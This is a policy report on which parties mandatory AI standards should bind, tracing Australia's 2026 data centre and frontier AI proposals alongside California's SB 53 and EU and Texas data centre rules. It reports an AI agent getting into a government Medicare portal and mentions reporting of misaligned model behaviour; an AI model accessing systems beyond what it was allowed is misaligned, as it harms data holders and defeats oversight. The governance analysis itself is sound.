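# What mandatory AI standards should regulate: data centres, computing power, training runs or AI developers

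## What a duty can attach to

Mandatory AI standards are legal rules on how companies build, secure, test or use artificial intelligence, with penalties for breaking them. A government can apply such a rule to the operator of a data centre, a firm that rents out computing power, whoever carries out a very large training run, or the company that develops the most capable models. Australia is the main current case. It started in July 2026 with planned standards for large data centres, and in November it announced binding rules for all "frontier AI" companies operating there. The law firm Piper Alderman noted in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the announcement did not include the thresholds that would determine which companies and models are covered.

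A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Legal definitions are more precise, but they differ. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", while a 2023 United States executive order, since rescinded, used "dual-use foundation models". The Institute for Law & AI warns in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that these terms are not synonyms, so a model can meet one jurisdiction's definition but not another's.

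The word "standard" can mean a voluntary document or a legal requirement. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes technical standards, which expert committees agree on and companies can choose to adopt. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A company may follow it because customers ask for a certificate, but no authority fines a company for ignoring it. Australia's existing Voluntary AI Safety Standard is also non-binding, as Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia's AI Future* points out. Its ten guardrails are consistent with leading international standards, according to SafeAI-Aus' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard (10 Guardrails)*. By contrast, *Office of AI*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, says the government will legislate the new Australian standards, which will include mandatory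 requirements.

A law can also refer to technical standards without making them compulsory. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Developers must then keep to what they have published, but the law does not name any ISO standard they must follow.

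### From the power supply to the released model

Training a frontier model requires a building with a very large electricity supply. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a data centre as a facility that hosts computing clusters, which are groups of linked computers that work on a task together, and provides the infrastructure to run them. The data centre operator controls the site, power, cooling and physical access, so it can observe how much electricity comes in, how much heat goes out and who enters. European rules already require owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity to report information such as energy consumption, data traffic and the use of waste heat. An operator can measure all of this without looking inside the computers, so the figures do not identify the model on them.

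A duty can also attach to the chips. Frontier models are trained on AI accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. In 2024, a single large cluster held tens of thousands of them. The data centre's operator may own the chips or lease space to a company that brings its own. If it leases the space, it can see only how much power the company uses and how much data passes through the network connection.

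A compute provider makes chips available for AI work, and is usually a cloud company that rents them out by the hour. It can grant or withdraw access. Heim and colleagues interviewed commercial providers and found that they already collect customers' names and payment details, the hardware each customer has ordered, the hours of use, the power draw of a cluster and the traffic between its machines. Some also record how hard each chip is working. From such data a provider can probably recognise a very large training run, which in 2024 typically meant tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, regular patterns of communication between them, and little traffic to the internet. Providers design their services so that they cannot ordinarily inspect a customer's code or data, so they have no direct way to find out what a model is learning.

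The developer controls what runs on the rented machines. Its researchers first try out designs, algorithms and datasets. They then start the main training run, often called pre-training, which uses a large body of data to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Afterwards, the developer refines the model with smaller datasets (fine-tuning) and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. The developer sees the code, the data and the model's progress at every step, but its knowledge is still limited. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that dangerous properties, if they arise at all, are likely to arise during training, when a model's capabilities and tendencies are also hardest to establish.

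Responsibility for security is divided in the same way. The provider guards the premises, keeps the hardware's basic software up to date and runs the firewalls, while the developer controls which of its employees can access the model and how well those employees are trained. Neither can secure the model alone, because the provider's safeguards are of little help if the developer hands out passwords carelessly.

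Testing should follow training. The developer decides what to test for and whether outsiders may take part, and an outside evaluator sees only what the developer lets it see. The developer may also use the model inside the company, for instance to write software, before releasing it and sometimes without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment. The compute provider may notice that the chips are now running a finished model, but the public can't see this, and neither can a regulator unless a law requires the developer to report it.

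How much control a developer has after releasing a model depends on how it releases it. If the developer keeps the model on its own or rented servers and lets customers send requests, it can log what they do and cut them off. If it publishes the model's parameters, also called weights, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and the developer loses sight of most of the use. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) caution in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, that developers may lack information on the downstream impact of their models, especially open ones.

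One company may hold several of these roles. Google, for example, runs data centres, rents out chips and trains its own models. Heim and colleagues therefore want rules for providers to cover computing power that a company supplies to itself, since a developer could otherwise avoid the rules by not classing itself as a customer.

### Counting computation

Several of these laws depend on an amount of arithmetic, measured in FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP, which measures an amount of work, is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Compute generally means computing power and the chips that supply it, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as the total computational resources used to train a model.

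A hypothetical cluster has 20,000 chips, each able to perform at most 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend part of a real training run waiting for data. If these chips average 40 per cent of their top speed, the cluster performs 20,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so a training run of that length uses about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and below the 10^26 threshold in California's law.

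A compute provider would arrive at a different number. It knows how many chips the customer had and for how long, which Heim and colleagues call a "compute budget". At full speed, the same chips could have performed 1.7 × 10^26 operations in that time. This is the maximum for any single run, and it exceeds California's threshold even though the actual run did not. The provider also cannot tell from the budget how the customer used the chips. Ten successive runs of about 7 × 10^24 FLOP each would have used the same chips for the same hundred days, and none would have reached even the European threshold.

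Inference, the use of a trained model to produce answers or actions, also consumes compute. If one answer takes 10^15 operations, the training run in the example uses as much compute as about 69 billion answers. Inference compute is separate from training compute, so a developer can run a model a hundred times longer on a question, and often get a better result, without changing the model's training compute.

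### Bearer, trigger and demand

Arguments about AI standards often conflate three questions: who bears a duty, what triggers it, and what it requires. The bearer is the person or company that must act and faces the penalty for not acting. The trigger is the fact that brings the duty into force. In the United States, for example, a bank with at least $250 billion in assets comes under closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. The bank bears the duty, the size of its balance sheet triggers it, and the bank must do whatever the closer supervision requires.

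For AI models, Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible triggers for a duty into four groups: features of the developer, such as its number of employees; the resources used to build the model, such as training compute; features of the model itself, such as its score on a test of hacking skill; and its impact, such as the number of people who use it. A data centre's grid connection, which they do not list, could also be a trigger. They stress that a trigger is useful only once someone can measure it. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, but it can score a model only once the model exists and count users only after release, which is too late for rules on how it chose the training data. It also matters whether anyone else can check the figure, because a developer that alone decides whether a law covers it may well decide that it is exempt.

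SB 53 uses a training-compute threshold to determine which developers it regulates. AGORA (2025), an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025*. The law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its duties fall on the "frontier developer", the person who has trained such a model or has started to. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, has more duties.

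Three imaginary companies show how this works:

- A start-up with revenue of $50 million trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It is a frontier developer, so it must publish basic information when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents. It need not publish a safety framework.
- A company with revenue of $30 billion carries out the run from the example above, at 6.9 × 10^25. If that is its largest model, the law does not reach it at all, however rich it is.
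- A third company has both the revenue and a run above the line. It must publish a framework and follow it.

The cloud firm that rented out the chips appears nowhere in this, because on the law's wording it has not trained anything.

Once the law applies to a large developer, many of its requirements have little to do with the training run that triggered them. The framework has to cover the company's internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models in-house. In-house use needs its own provisions because the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

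What a duty requires can change while its bearer and trigger stay much the same. Like SB 53, SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, bound developers and applied at a threshold of 10^26 operations (an amendment added a training cost of at least $100 million). As Ball and Ramakrishnan recount, it would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm, and the state's attorney general could have sought damages. SB 53 relies mainly on what the Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, calls "disclosure and transparency obligations". People could object to SB 1047's liability rules without objecting to its compute threshold, though critics often raised both complaints together.

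### The four positions

The facility position places duties on the data centre operator, triggered by the size of the site. Australia's consultation paper of September 2026 takes this approach for energy and water. According to Mondaq's summary, *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026), the paper exempts sites with a grid connection below 30 megawatts and places the heaviest duties on those above 100 megawatts.

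Under the compute-provider position, duties fall on the firms that supply computing power. Heim and colleagues would require these firms to secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify who their large customers are and what kind of work they run, and in some cases refuse service.

Under the training-run position, any person or company that starts a training run above a set number of FLOP has duties for that run. The duties fall on the person or company because a run itself cannot be fined.

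A duty can attach to the AI developer as an organisation. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger such as the developer's annual spending on AI research or on compute. The rules would then cover all of the developer's activities, including how it protects secret algorithms and watches for sabotage by insiders.

| Target | Who is in control | What that party can observe | Typical duty |
|---|---|---|---|
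| Facility | Data centre operator | Power, cooling, water, physical access | Report energy use; secure the site |
| Computing power | Compute provider | Customer's identity, chips and hours used, load patterns; not code or data | Know-your-customer checks; keep records |
| Training run | Whoever starts the run, normally the developer | Planned and actual FLOP, data, test results | Notify an authority; assess the model's risks |
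| Company | Developer | All of its models, internal deployment, staff conduct, incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents |

A legislature can choose more than one row. Heim and colleagues offer their scheme as a complement to rules for developers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for some rules on models and uses. SB 53 falls in the last two rows because a training run brings a company under the law, which then regulates the company's conduct.

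## Australia's proposed AI standards: from data centres to frontier companies

In December 2025 the Australian government relied on existing laws to deal with AI. By November 2026 it was promising new duties and a regulator to enforce them, and had changed its mind about which companies those duties should cover.

| Date | Step | Who would have to act | What would bring them under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
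| December 2025 | National AI Plan | Nobody new | Existing laws only |
| March 2026 | Data centre expectations | Data centre developers, voluntarily | Building a large data centre |
| 15 July | Prime Minister's speech | Operators of large data centres | Size, not yet defined |
| September | Consultation paper | Data centre operators; labs that train in Australia | A grid connection of 30 megawatts or more; large-scale training in Australia |
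| 12 October | Committee's letter | Developers of frontier models | Deploying models or agents in Australia |
| 10 November | Government announcement | Frontier AI companies | Operating in Australia |
| Late November | Committee's final report | Frontier AI labs; holders of an infrastructure licence | Not settled |

### Guidance without penalties

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's Labor government published its National AI Plan in December 2025. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, and the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, emphasised the economy in their launch release, *National AI Plan*, calling the plan a roadmap to "an AI-enabled economy". The plan created no new class of regulated company, but it set up an AI Safety Institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* said the institute would monitor and test AI systems and advise Australia's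 existing regulators.

Unions welcomed the institute, and Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions told Region (2025) that it would play an essential role in holding technology companies accountable. But the institute's job was to test and advise, so another regulator would have had to impose any penalty, under a law not written for AI.

In March 2026 the government published non-binding expectations for data centres and AI infrastructure developers. They mainly addressed how large sites affect other users' electricity and water. The energy minister, Chris Bowen, told Mediaweek that he wanted data centres to support the grid and new renewable investment while energy prices stayed low for consumers.

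### July: the data centre operator

On 15 July, in a speech at the University of Sydney, Albanese said he would turn these expectations into law. A release of the same day, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton's *AI in Australia's interests*, listed what large data centres would have to do:

- underwrite their own new power supply, which means committing enough money for someone to build it
- pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid
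- reduce their power use when the grid is under strain
- use water as efficiently as possible

White & Case's *Australian AI Update* adds that operators would pay for any extra water infrastructure they needed and would have to be net generators of energy. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin also reported the "net-generators" rule.

At this stage, the proposed duties fell on data centre operators. When an interviewer asked whether the standards would help Australia build its own technology, Ayres replied, "We will be legislating standards for large data centres," according to a transcript from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In their release, the ministers promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control, but they set out no safety duties for the companies doing the training. The government planned to announce its consumer safety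 priorities separately.

Albanese was trying to attract these companies as well as regulate them. He did not want to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk" (International Business Times Australia, *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards*, 2026), because Australia might then miss out on the investment altogether. In return for the new duties, operators would get clearer and faster approvals under one national framework.

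A new Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department would draft the standards, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Albanese also needed the support of the states, which handle most planning decisions. National Cabinet, where the Prime Minister meets the heads of the state and territory governments, considered the plan on 26 August. It decided that the Commonwealth would legislate the standards for large data centres, while the states and territories would keep control of local planning and approvals. In September, Victoria proposed its own measures on renewable energy, water and new data centre development, which were broadly in line with the national ones, according to Mondaq (2026).

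### September: megawatts and onshore training

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) asked the public for comments from 18 September to 9 October, the dates given in PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026). Its consultation paper proposed three tiers:

- **Below 30 megawatts:** the standards do not apply.
- **30 to 100 megawatts:** baseline requirements apply, but the government had still to decide what they would be.
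- **Above 100 megawatts, or a cumulative portfolio of 150 megawatts or more:** substantial requirements apply.

The measure is a site's "ultimate electricity network connection capacity". The word "ultimate" suggests that an operator could not avoid the standards by opening a first stage of 25 megawatts on a site planned for 200. The portfolio rule looks at a company's combined capacity, so a company could not avoid the top tier by splitting capacity between sites. Two sites of 80 megawatts each would have only baseline duties if the government counted them separately, but together they come to 160 megawatts, which puts the company in the top tier.

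Measuring data centres in megawatts does not distinguish AI from other computing. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026) notes that data centres also power services such as banking. A 120-megawatt site that ran only bank accounts and online shops would be in the top tier. If a lab rented chips at several 20-megawatt sites, each with a different owner, none of those sites would come under the standards. Using megawatts makes sense for rules on energy and water, because the strain on the grid is the same whatever the chips are doing, but it would be a poor way to find dangerous models.

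The duties for the top tier fall into four areas. On energy, operators would have to bring forward enough new renewable generation to offset their whole demand. They would also have to retire renewable electricity certificates to match their annual consumption, which takes the certificates off the market so that nobody else can claim the same electricity. A site that drew 100 megawatts all year would need certificates for 876,000 megawatt-hours. Operators could buy them through long-term contracts with power producers, on the spot market or from an electricity retailer. The requirement for new generation is more demanding, because certificates from an old wind farm add nothing to the supply. Operators would also have to manage their demand at peak times and avoid raising network costs for other users.

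On water, operators would have to prioritise efficient cooling, use recycled or non-potable water, and show that the site could cope with drought. They would consult local communities, First Nations peoples and councils, use local suppliers and avoid sensitive areas. The last area is worker training. Mondaq sees a real risk that large projects will draw labour away from other critical sectors.

Some of these data centres were already going through approvals, and the government had not decided how to treat them. It suggested that operators above a certain size could submit compliance plans during development. It also considered varying companies' requirements according to how much influence each has over how a facility is built and run, because the company that builds a data centre may not be the one that runs it.

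The paper covers AI training separately. Frontier labs "authorised" to carry out large-scale training in Australia could have to meet minimum expectations on safety and security, including disclosing reportable AI incidents to the Australian authorities. International Business Times Australia describes these conditions as binding. Mondaq's wording, that they "could" apply, is safer because the government was still asking what information developers should have to provide. PM&C's paper also has headings on investment in local skills and research, and on support for writers, musicians, artists and journalists.

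These conditions made developers the second group with duties under the standards, but only if they trained models in Australia. A lab that trained its models in the United States and sold access to them in Sydney would have had no duties under this part, however capable the models were. The government focused on onshore training because it feared that Australia would host the machines while the intellectual property and profits went abroad, and because it believed that local training would give its authorities more "access and influence" with frontier companies, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Conditions that apply only to onshore training may give a lab a reason to train elsewhere.

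### October: deployment replaces training as the trigger

In late September it became public that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal in June. The portal held statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI had not told the government about the incident until September. The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a parliamentary inquiry, was still taking evidence but sent Albanese early advice in a letter dated 12 October. Its Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and its Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, both signed the letter, so the advice had support from both sides of parliament.

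UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, relaying an ABC News report, sets out the main proposals. Developers that deploy frontier models and autonomous agents in Australia should track incidents and report them promptly, within clear deadlines. Leading AI companies should undergo independent safety audits by experts who have access to company systems and must report the risks and incidents they find to the government.

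The committee's important change to the consultation paper was to replace "train" with "deploy". The imaginary lab that trains in the United States and sells access in Sydney had no incident duties under the September conditions, but would have them under the committee's proposal. The committee still tied one condition to onshore training, proposing that companies that train frontier models in Australia should give the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, early access to new models.

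In its letter, the committee also urged the government to review the protection of its own data repositories immediately, and asked for monitoring of the risk that people use AI to develop biological weapons. It still supported data centre standards, including national rules on resource use, electricity generation and community consultation, and recommended reserving some computing capacity for national security and university research.

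### November: every frontier company that operates in Australia

On 10 November Albanese and three of his ministers announced "strong mandatory safety and security protections" that would "apply to all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia". The wording comes from their joint statement, which iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* quotes. Piper Alderman lists six duties. Frontier AI companies would have to:

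- keep security controls in place from development through to deployment
- find and manage any serious risks that their models pose
- let independent evaluators assess their models
- report incidents rapidly to the Australian government
- publish a safety and security framework and keep it up to date
- adapt when the standards and rules change along with the technology

The firm notes that each of the six duties reflects a recommendation in the committee's letter. Several resemble what California's SB 53 already requires, especially the published framework. Independent evaluation goes further than publishing a document, because the company has to let somebody else check its models. The sixth duty could be the broadest, depending on how parliament drafts it. If the regulator can update the standards itself, a company's obligations could grow without a new act of parliament.

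The duties now fell on the developer as a company. "Development" in the first duty would naturally include work done before a model's release, and none of the six duties is limited to models trained in Australia. "Operate" still needs a definition. A developer that sells subscriptions to Australians and has an office in Sydney operates in Australia on any ordinary reading. It is less clear whether the word covers a foreign company that publishes a model's weights and has no staff, customers or servers in Australia.

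A new "targeted regulator" would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". The AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise, and officials told Information Age that it would also carry out the independent assessments. The National AI Plan gave the institute a smaller role in 2025, which was to advise existing regulators. The defence minister, Richard Marles, defended outside checks in general terms, telling reporters that AI capabilities needed "greater risk management" (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards*, 2026).

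The ministers planned to add the new duties to those for data centres in the same AI Standards legislation, and some companies may fall under both. OpenAI, for instance, is involved in building a very large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney. Whether it would have duties for that site as well as for its models depends on who counts as the operator.

### The Rapid Review

The government also released the recommendations of a Rapid Review, which it had commissioned in September after OpenAI reported the Medicare incident. PM&C led the review with several other agencies. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). It did not publish the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

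The review recommended considering compulsory AI safety reporting with fixed time limits. Companies would report cyber incidents involving AI agents and misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. This goes beyond ordinary data breach laws, since a model can misbehave without exposing personal information. The review also recommended that the government explore protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

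Under the more severe proposals, agencies would consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a new offence of failure to prevent. A company would commit this offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and it had not taken reasonable steps to stop the harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, explained the aim by comparison with firearms, saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". California's vetoed SB 1047 also required reasonable care, but it relied on civil damages.

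The government can accept many of these recommendations without adopting the measures they describe, because the wording is only to "consider" or "explore" them. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reports that the government will accept the recommendation on a failure-to-prevent offence, but on 10 November no such offence existed, even in draft.

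In response to the incident, Home Affairs also ordered a stocktake of systems across government, due by March 2027, to find weak configurations that an AI agent could exploit.

### The committee's final report

In late November, the committee published its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, which contains 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises them and stresses that they do not change the law.

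For frontier labs, the committee recommends active monitoring of risks, clear deadlines for reporting incidents, and independent evaluation and auditing. It says evaluators could be embedded in a lab with "employee-like access" to its systems and activities. Unlike ordinary outside testers, they could follow a model through training and observe how the company uses it internally. For labs that train abroad, the committee suggests that the international network of AI safety institutes could meet the same requirement, so Australia would not need to send its own staff to every lab.

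The committee proposed limited-use protection for incident reports because a company that expects to be fined for what it admits will admit as little as it can. In its letter, the committee wanted to restrict how regulators could use information that a frontier company had disclosed voluntarily. The final report would extend the protection to information that companies must give certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity. Regulators could not use that information to impose penalties, but they could still investigate independently and penalise the company for what they found. The extension matters because the government plans to make reporting compulsory, and a protection limited to voluntary disclosures would then cover few reports. The ministers did not mention limited-use protection on 10 November, but they accepted the Rapid Review's recommendation to explore something similar.

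In Recommendation 25, the committee proposes a licensing framework for data centres to enforce what it calls the AI Infrastructure Standards, with nationally consistent rules on power, water and location. It says data centres should bring their own power, and the government should consider requiring significant projects to reserve computing capacity for public-interest uses. A licence is stronger than a duty backed by fines because the issuing authority can usually refuse or withdraw it, which would stop the data centre from operating and earning revenue.

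The committee also considered benefits that both infrastructure developers and their tenants could provide, such as local jobs and access to computing capacity. If the government takes this approach, some obligations first placed on data centres would pass to the companies renting space in them, which may be cloud companies or AI developers.

Some conditions would still apply specifically to training in Australia. If a lab does frontier training there, Australian agencies should have early access. Companies that train there should also account for their training data, and the committee suggests they could disclose it, summarise it or keep "auditable records" of it.

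### What scientists, technology workers and AI companies wanted

In its *Submission* to the committee, the Australian Academy of Science focused more on who should have computing power than on who should be regulated. It noted that in June the United States restricted the most advanced models to its own nationals, which briefly cut off Australian researchers and companies. The Academy asked for a ten-year national strategy for high-performance computing, funded at $200 million a year, and wanted the government to know what types of research data commercial data centres store.

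In *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, the Australian Academy of Science welcomed the final report's idea of setting aside computing power but argued that this would not meet the country's needs. It proposed a levy of 2.5 per cent on the revenue of AI companies, data centre operators and hyperscalers, which are the largest cloud companies. Since developers, compute providers and data centre operators would all pay, there would be no need to choose between them, but the levy would not make any model safer.

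The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, raised a practical objection to the November plan by asking who would do the evaluating. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, wanted the government to set clear capability requirements for those who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Even when a company allows evaluation as required, the public may learn little if the evaluators lack the skill to find anything.

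The United States Studies Centre, a think tank, saw the standards as a bargaining tool. Its paper *Sovereignty through managed dependence* recommends allowing American data centres to be built in Australia only in exchange for commitments to give Australians access to inference. The purpose of this condition would be to help Australians use frontier models, not to control the models' risks. The think tank would also limit the AI Safety Institute to national security evaluations, a narrower task than the government intends.

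The committee found that AI companies saw current copyright arrangements as a barrier to training in Australia. It wants a mechanism that pays rights holders, and would require companies to negotiate a commercial deal with those who are easy to identify and reach. The government has ruled out weakening copyright law to attract training. In a dissenting report, Senator Pocock argues that AI companies should have to seek rights holders' permission, and that parliament should leave copyright law unchanged for three years while the authorities enforce existing protections.

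### What Australia has not decided

The most important gap is the definition of a "frontier AI company". The government describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", which is too vague for a company to know whether it is covered. Piper Alderman expects the test to use compute, model capability, revenue or some other measure. These measures would cover different companies. For example, a revenue test could miss a small start-up with a very capable model.

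The six duties also have gaps. The government has not said what makes a risk "serious", which incidents companies must report, or how soon "rapidly" means. It has not yet decided how much access evaluators will get to models and trade secrets. Nor has it put a figure on the "significant penalties" or said whether directors and senior officers would be personally liable.

The committee did not settle who would need an infrastructure licence for a data centre, who would issue it or how it would fit with planning approvals. One site can have an owner, an operator, a cloud company that leases a hall and an AI developer that rents the cloud company's chips. A licence for the owner would be the easiest to enforce, because the owner cannot move the building. But the owner might not control how hard the chips run or what they are used for.

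The bill's timetable is also uncertain. In July the ministers expected the standards to become law in early 2027. In October UA.News, citing ABC News, reported that the bill would be introduced by the end of 2026 and passed in early 2027. In November Information Age reported that more details would come by the end of 2026 and that the bill would reach parliament in 2027. The 10 November announcement did not include draft legislation, and Albanese told reporters that day that the government was still writing it.

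## The case for regulating data centres

Australia started with data centres because it was worried about power and water, and for that purpose the operator is the obvious party to regulate. A data centre draws electricity through a particular substation, takes water from a particular catchment and makes noise that affects its neighbours, while the developer whose model runs there may be on another continent. If a government wants a data centre to cut power use during a heatwave or stop cooling chips with drinking water in a drought, it has to deal with the operator.

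A government might also regulate data centres to address the risks of AI itself. A 100-megawatt data centre is hard to hide and even harder to move. A company needs the state's permission to build one and usually to connect it to the grid, and the site holds the weights of any models trained or run there. A regulator would also deal with few companies. In Britain, ten operators earn 80 per cent of the industry's revenue and control two-thirds of its working capacity, according to the UK government's *Data centres*.

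### Reporting energy and water in Europe

Data centres use about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) cites projections of 945 by 2030. In the European Union, consumption could rise from 68 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 114 in 2030, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026).

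The EU has so far responded by making operators measure and report. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of sites of at least 500 kilowatts to send figures for the previous calendar year to a European database by 15 May each year. The figures cover the site's total energy use, the energy used by its computers alone, water use, reused heat and renewable supply. The database uses them to calculate ratios such as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A site that uses 120 gigawatt-hours, 100 of them for its computers, has a PUE of 1.2.

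The public currently sees only national and EU totals, because officials must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. In September 2026 the Commission adopted a scheme that would publish some of these figures on a label like those on household appliances. A site would get an A for a PUE of 1.15 or less and a G for a PUE above 1.90, with a similar scale for water (Linklaters, *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, 2026). Unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, the first labels will appear by 15 August 2027. The scheme doesn't limit energy or water use, so a site graded G could carry on as before. However, Linklaters expects lenders and public buyers to look at the grades, so a bad one might cost an operator money. The Commission is separately consulting on minimum performance standards and plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027.

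In California, the governor also signed seven bills on data centres at about the time of the Commission's announcement, according to ServerNews' *Брюссель наконец запустит систему оценки экоустойчивости дата-центров Евросоюза*. They cover the disclosure of water and electricity use and who pays for grid connections.

The European figures would be of little use to anyone looking for dangerous models. Operators report computing capacity as a benchmark score for ordinary servers and storage in petabytes, and the regulation has no indicator for AI accelerators. The figures also arrive late. A training run that lasted from January to April 2026 would raise the site's energy figure for that year, which is due in May 2027. By then the developer could have released and replaced the model.

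### Making the grid connection conditional

Texas has used a much stronger method. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, which manages the main Texas grid, to audit every data centre project waiting for a connection. ERCOT was considering requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the highest demand the grid had ever met, and about 90 per cent of that was for data centres. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), each project had to disclose:

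- any tax breaks or other public money it received or expected
- its expected annual and peak use of power and water, and how it would cool its equipment
- any power plant it was building for itself
- what it was doing about noise, light and traffic
- who owned or controlled it

A project that did not comply would get no connection. That same day, ERCOT stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. It also postponed "Batch Zero", its first joint study of large power users.

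Abbott had already seen some data centres fail to comply with a commission survey about power and water that carried no such threat (Greenberg Traurig, *Texas imposes new audit requirement for data center projects*). A data centre can't run without electricity, so the threat of losing it is harder to ignore than a survey. Most large projects also had money tied up in the queue. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), they had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt to enter Batch Zero, which is $5 million for a 100-megawatt site.

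On 21 September Abbott added a second pause, on environmental permits for data centres. The state had resumed issuing permits by 16 November. The grid pause lasted longer, and National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reported no public sign as of 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT's audit reports were due on 10 December.

The length of the queue is a poor guide to how much will be built. The commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects with a combined demand of 302 gigawatts from Batch Zero. A regulator that sets conditions on grid connection therefore has to separate real projects from speculative ones before it can learn much about either.

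The pause also did not cover sites under construction that already had approval to connect, sites in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, or sites that generate their own power, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). The last exception matters for any rule that relies on the grid, because a developer in a hurry can generate its own power with gas turbines. The second pause may have narrowed this exception, since a gas plant normally needs an emissions permit.

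Another weakness of connection as a point of control is that it happens only once. Cutting a site off later is drastic and also hurts its innocent customers. Texas has tried to add continuing duties. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires users of 75 megawatts or more to disclose information and curtail their demand (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). In November, the commission's staff proposed a standard contract that would allow audits and let ERCOT reallocate a customer's grid capacity in some circumstances. The infrastructure licence that Australia's parliamentary committee proposed would give a regulator similar power over a site that is already running.

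A government could attach conditions about AI to a data centre's grid connection. A legislature could deny power to a site until the operator names its tenants, or until an inspector has checked the locks on the chip halls. The Texas demand for ownership details comes closest to this. But National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) explains that the order covered AI, crypto-mining and cloud storage alike. None of the questions concerned what the computers would run. Grid engineers are also the wrong people to judge whether a model is safe. They could require a certificate from an agency that can judge this, but the agency would have to get its information from the developer, so the developer would need legal duties as well.

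### Guarding the weights

The best safety argument for imposing duties on data centres is that this could make trained models harder to steal. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, would occupy two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief could send the file out in about 27 minutes over a network connection of 10 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, it would take more than 18 days, leaving more time for somebody to notice. The people who control a data centre's doors and outgoing connections therefore strongly influence how easy the theft is.

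In a shared building, some of those people work for the data centre operator. EU law defines a "colocation" operator as one that sells "space, security, network access, power and cooling capacity" to customers who bring their own computers. A facility standard could require such an operator to vet everyone who enters the chip halls, record visits, control which storage devices leave and watch for unusual outgoing traffic. Without a law, customers can get these protections only by negotiating them into their leases.

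A data centre's operator can only partly protect a model, because a careless developer can still leak it. A tenant may also install its own network link, in which case the operator cannot control how fast data leaves.

### Incidents that operators already report

Regulation of data centres could build on existing incident reporting rules. Operators in the EU and Australia must already report incidents under cybersecurity law, and Britain is about to introduce a similar requirement.

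| Law | Data centres covered | First deadline | Later deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
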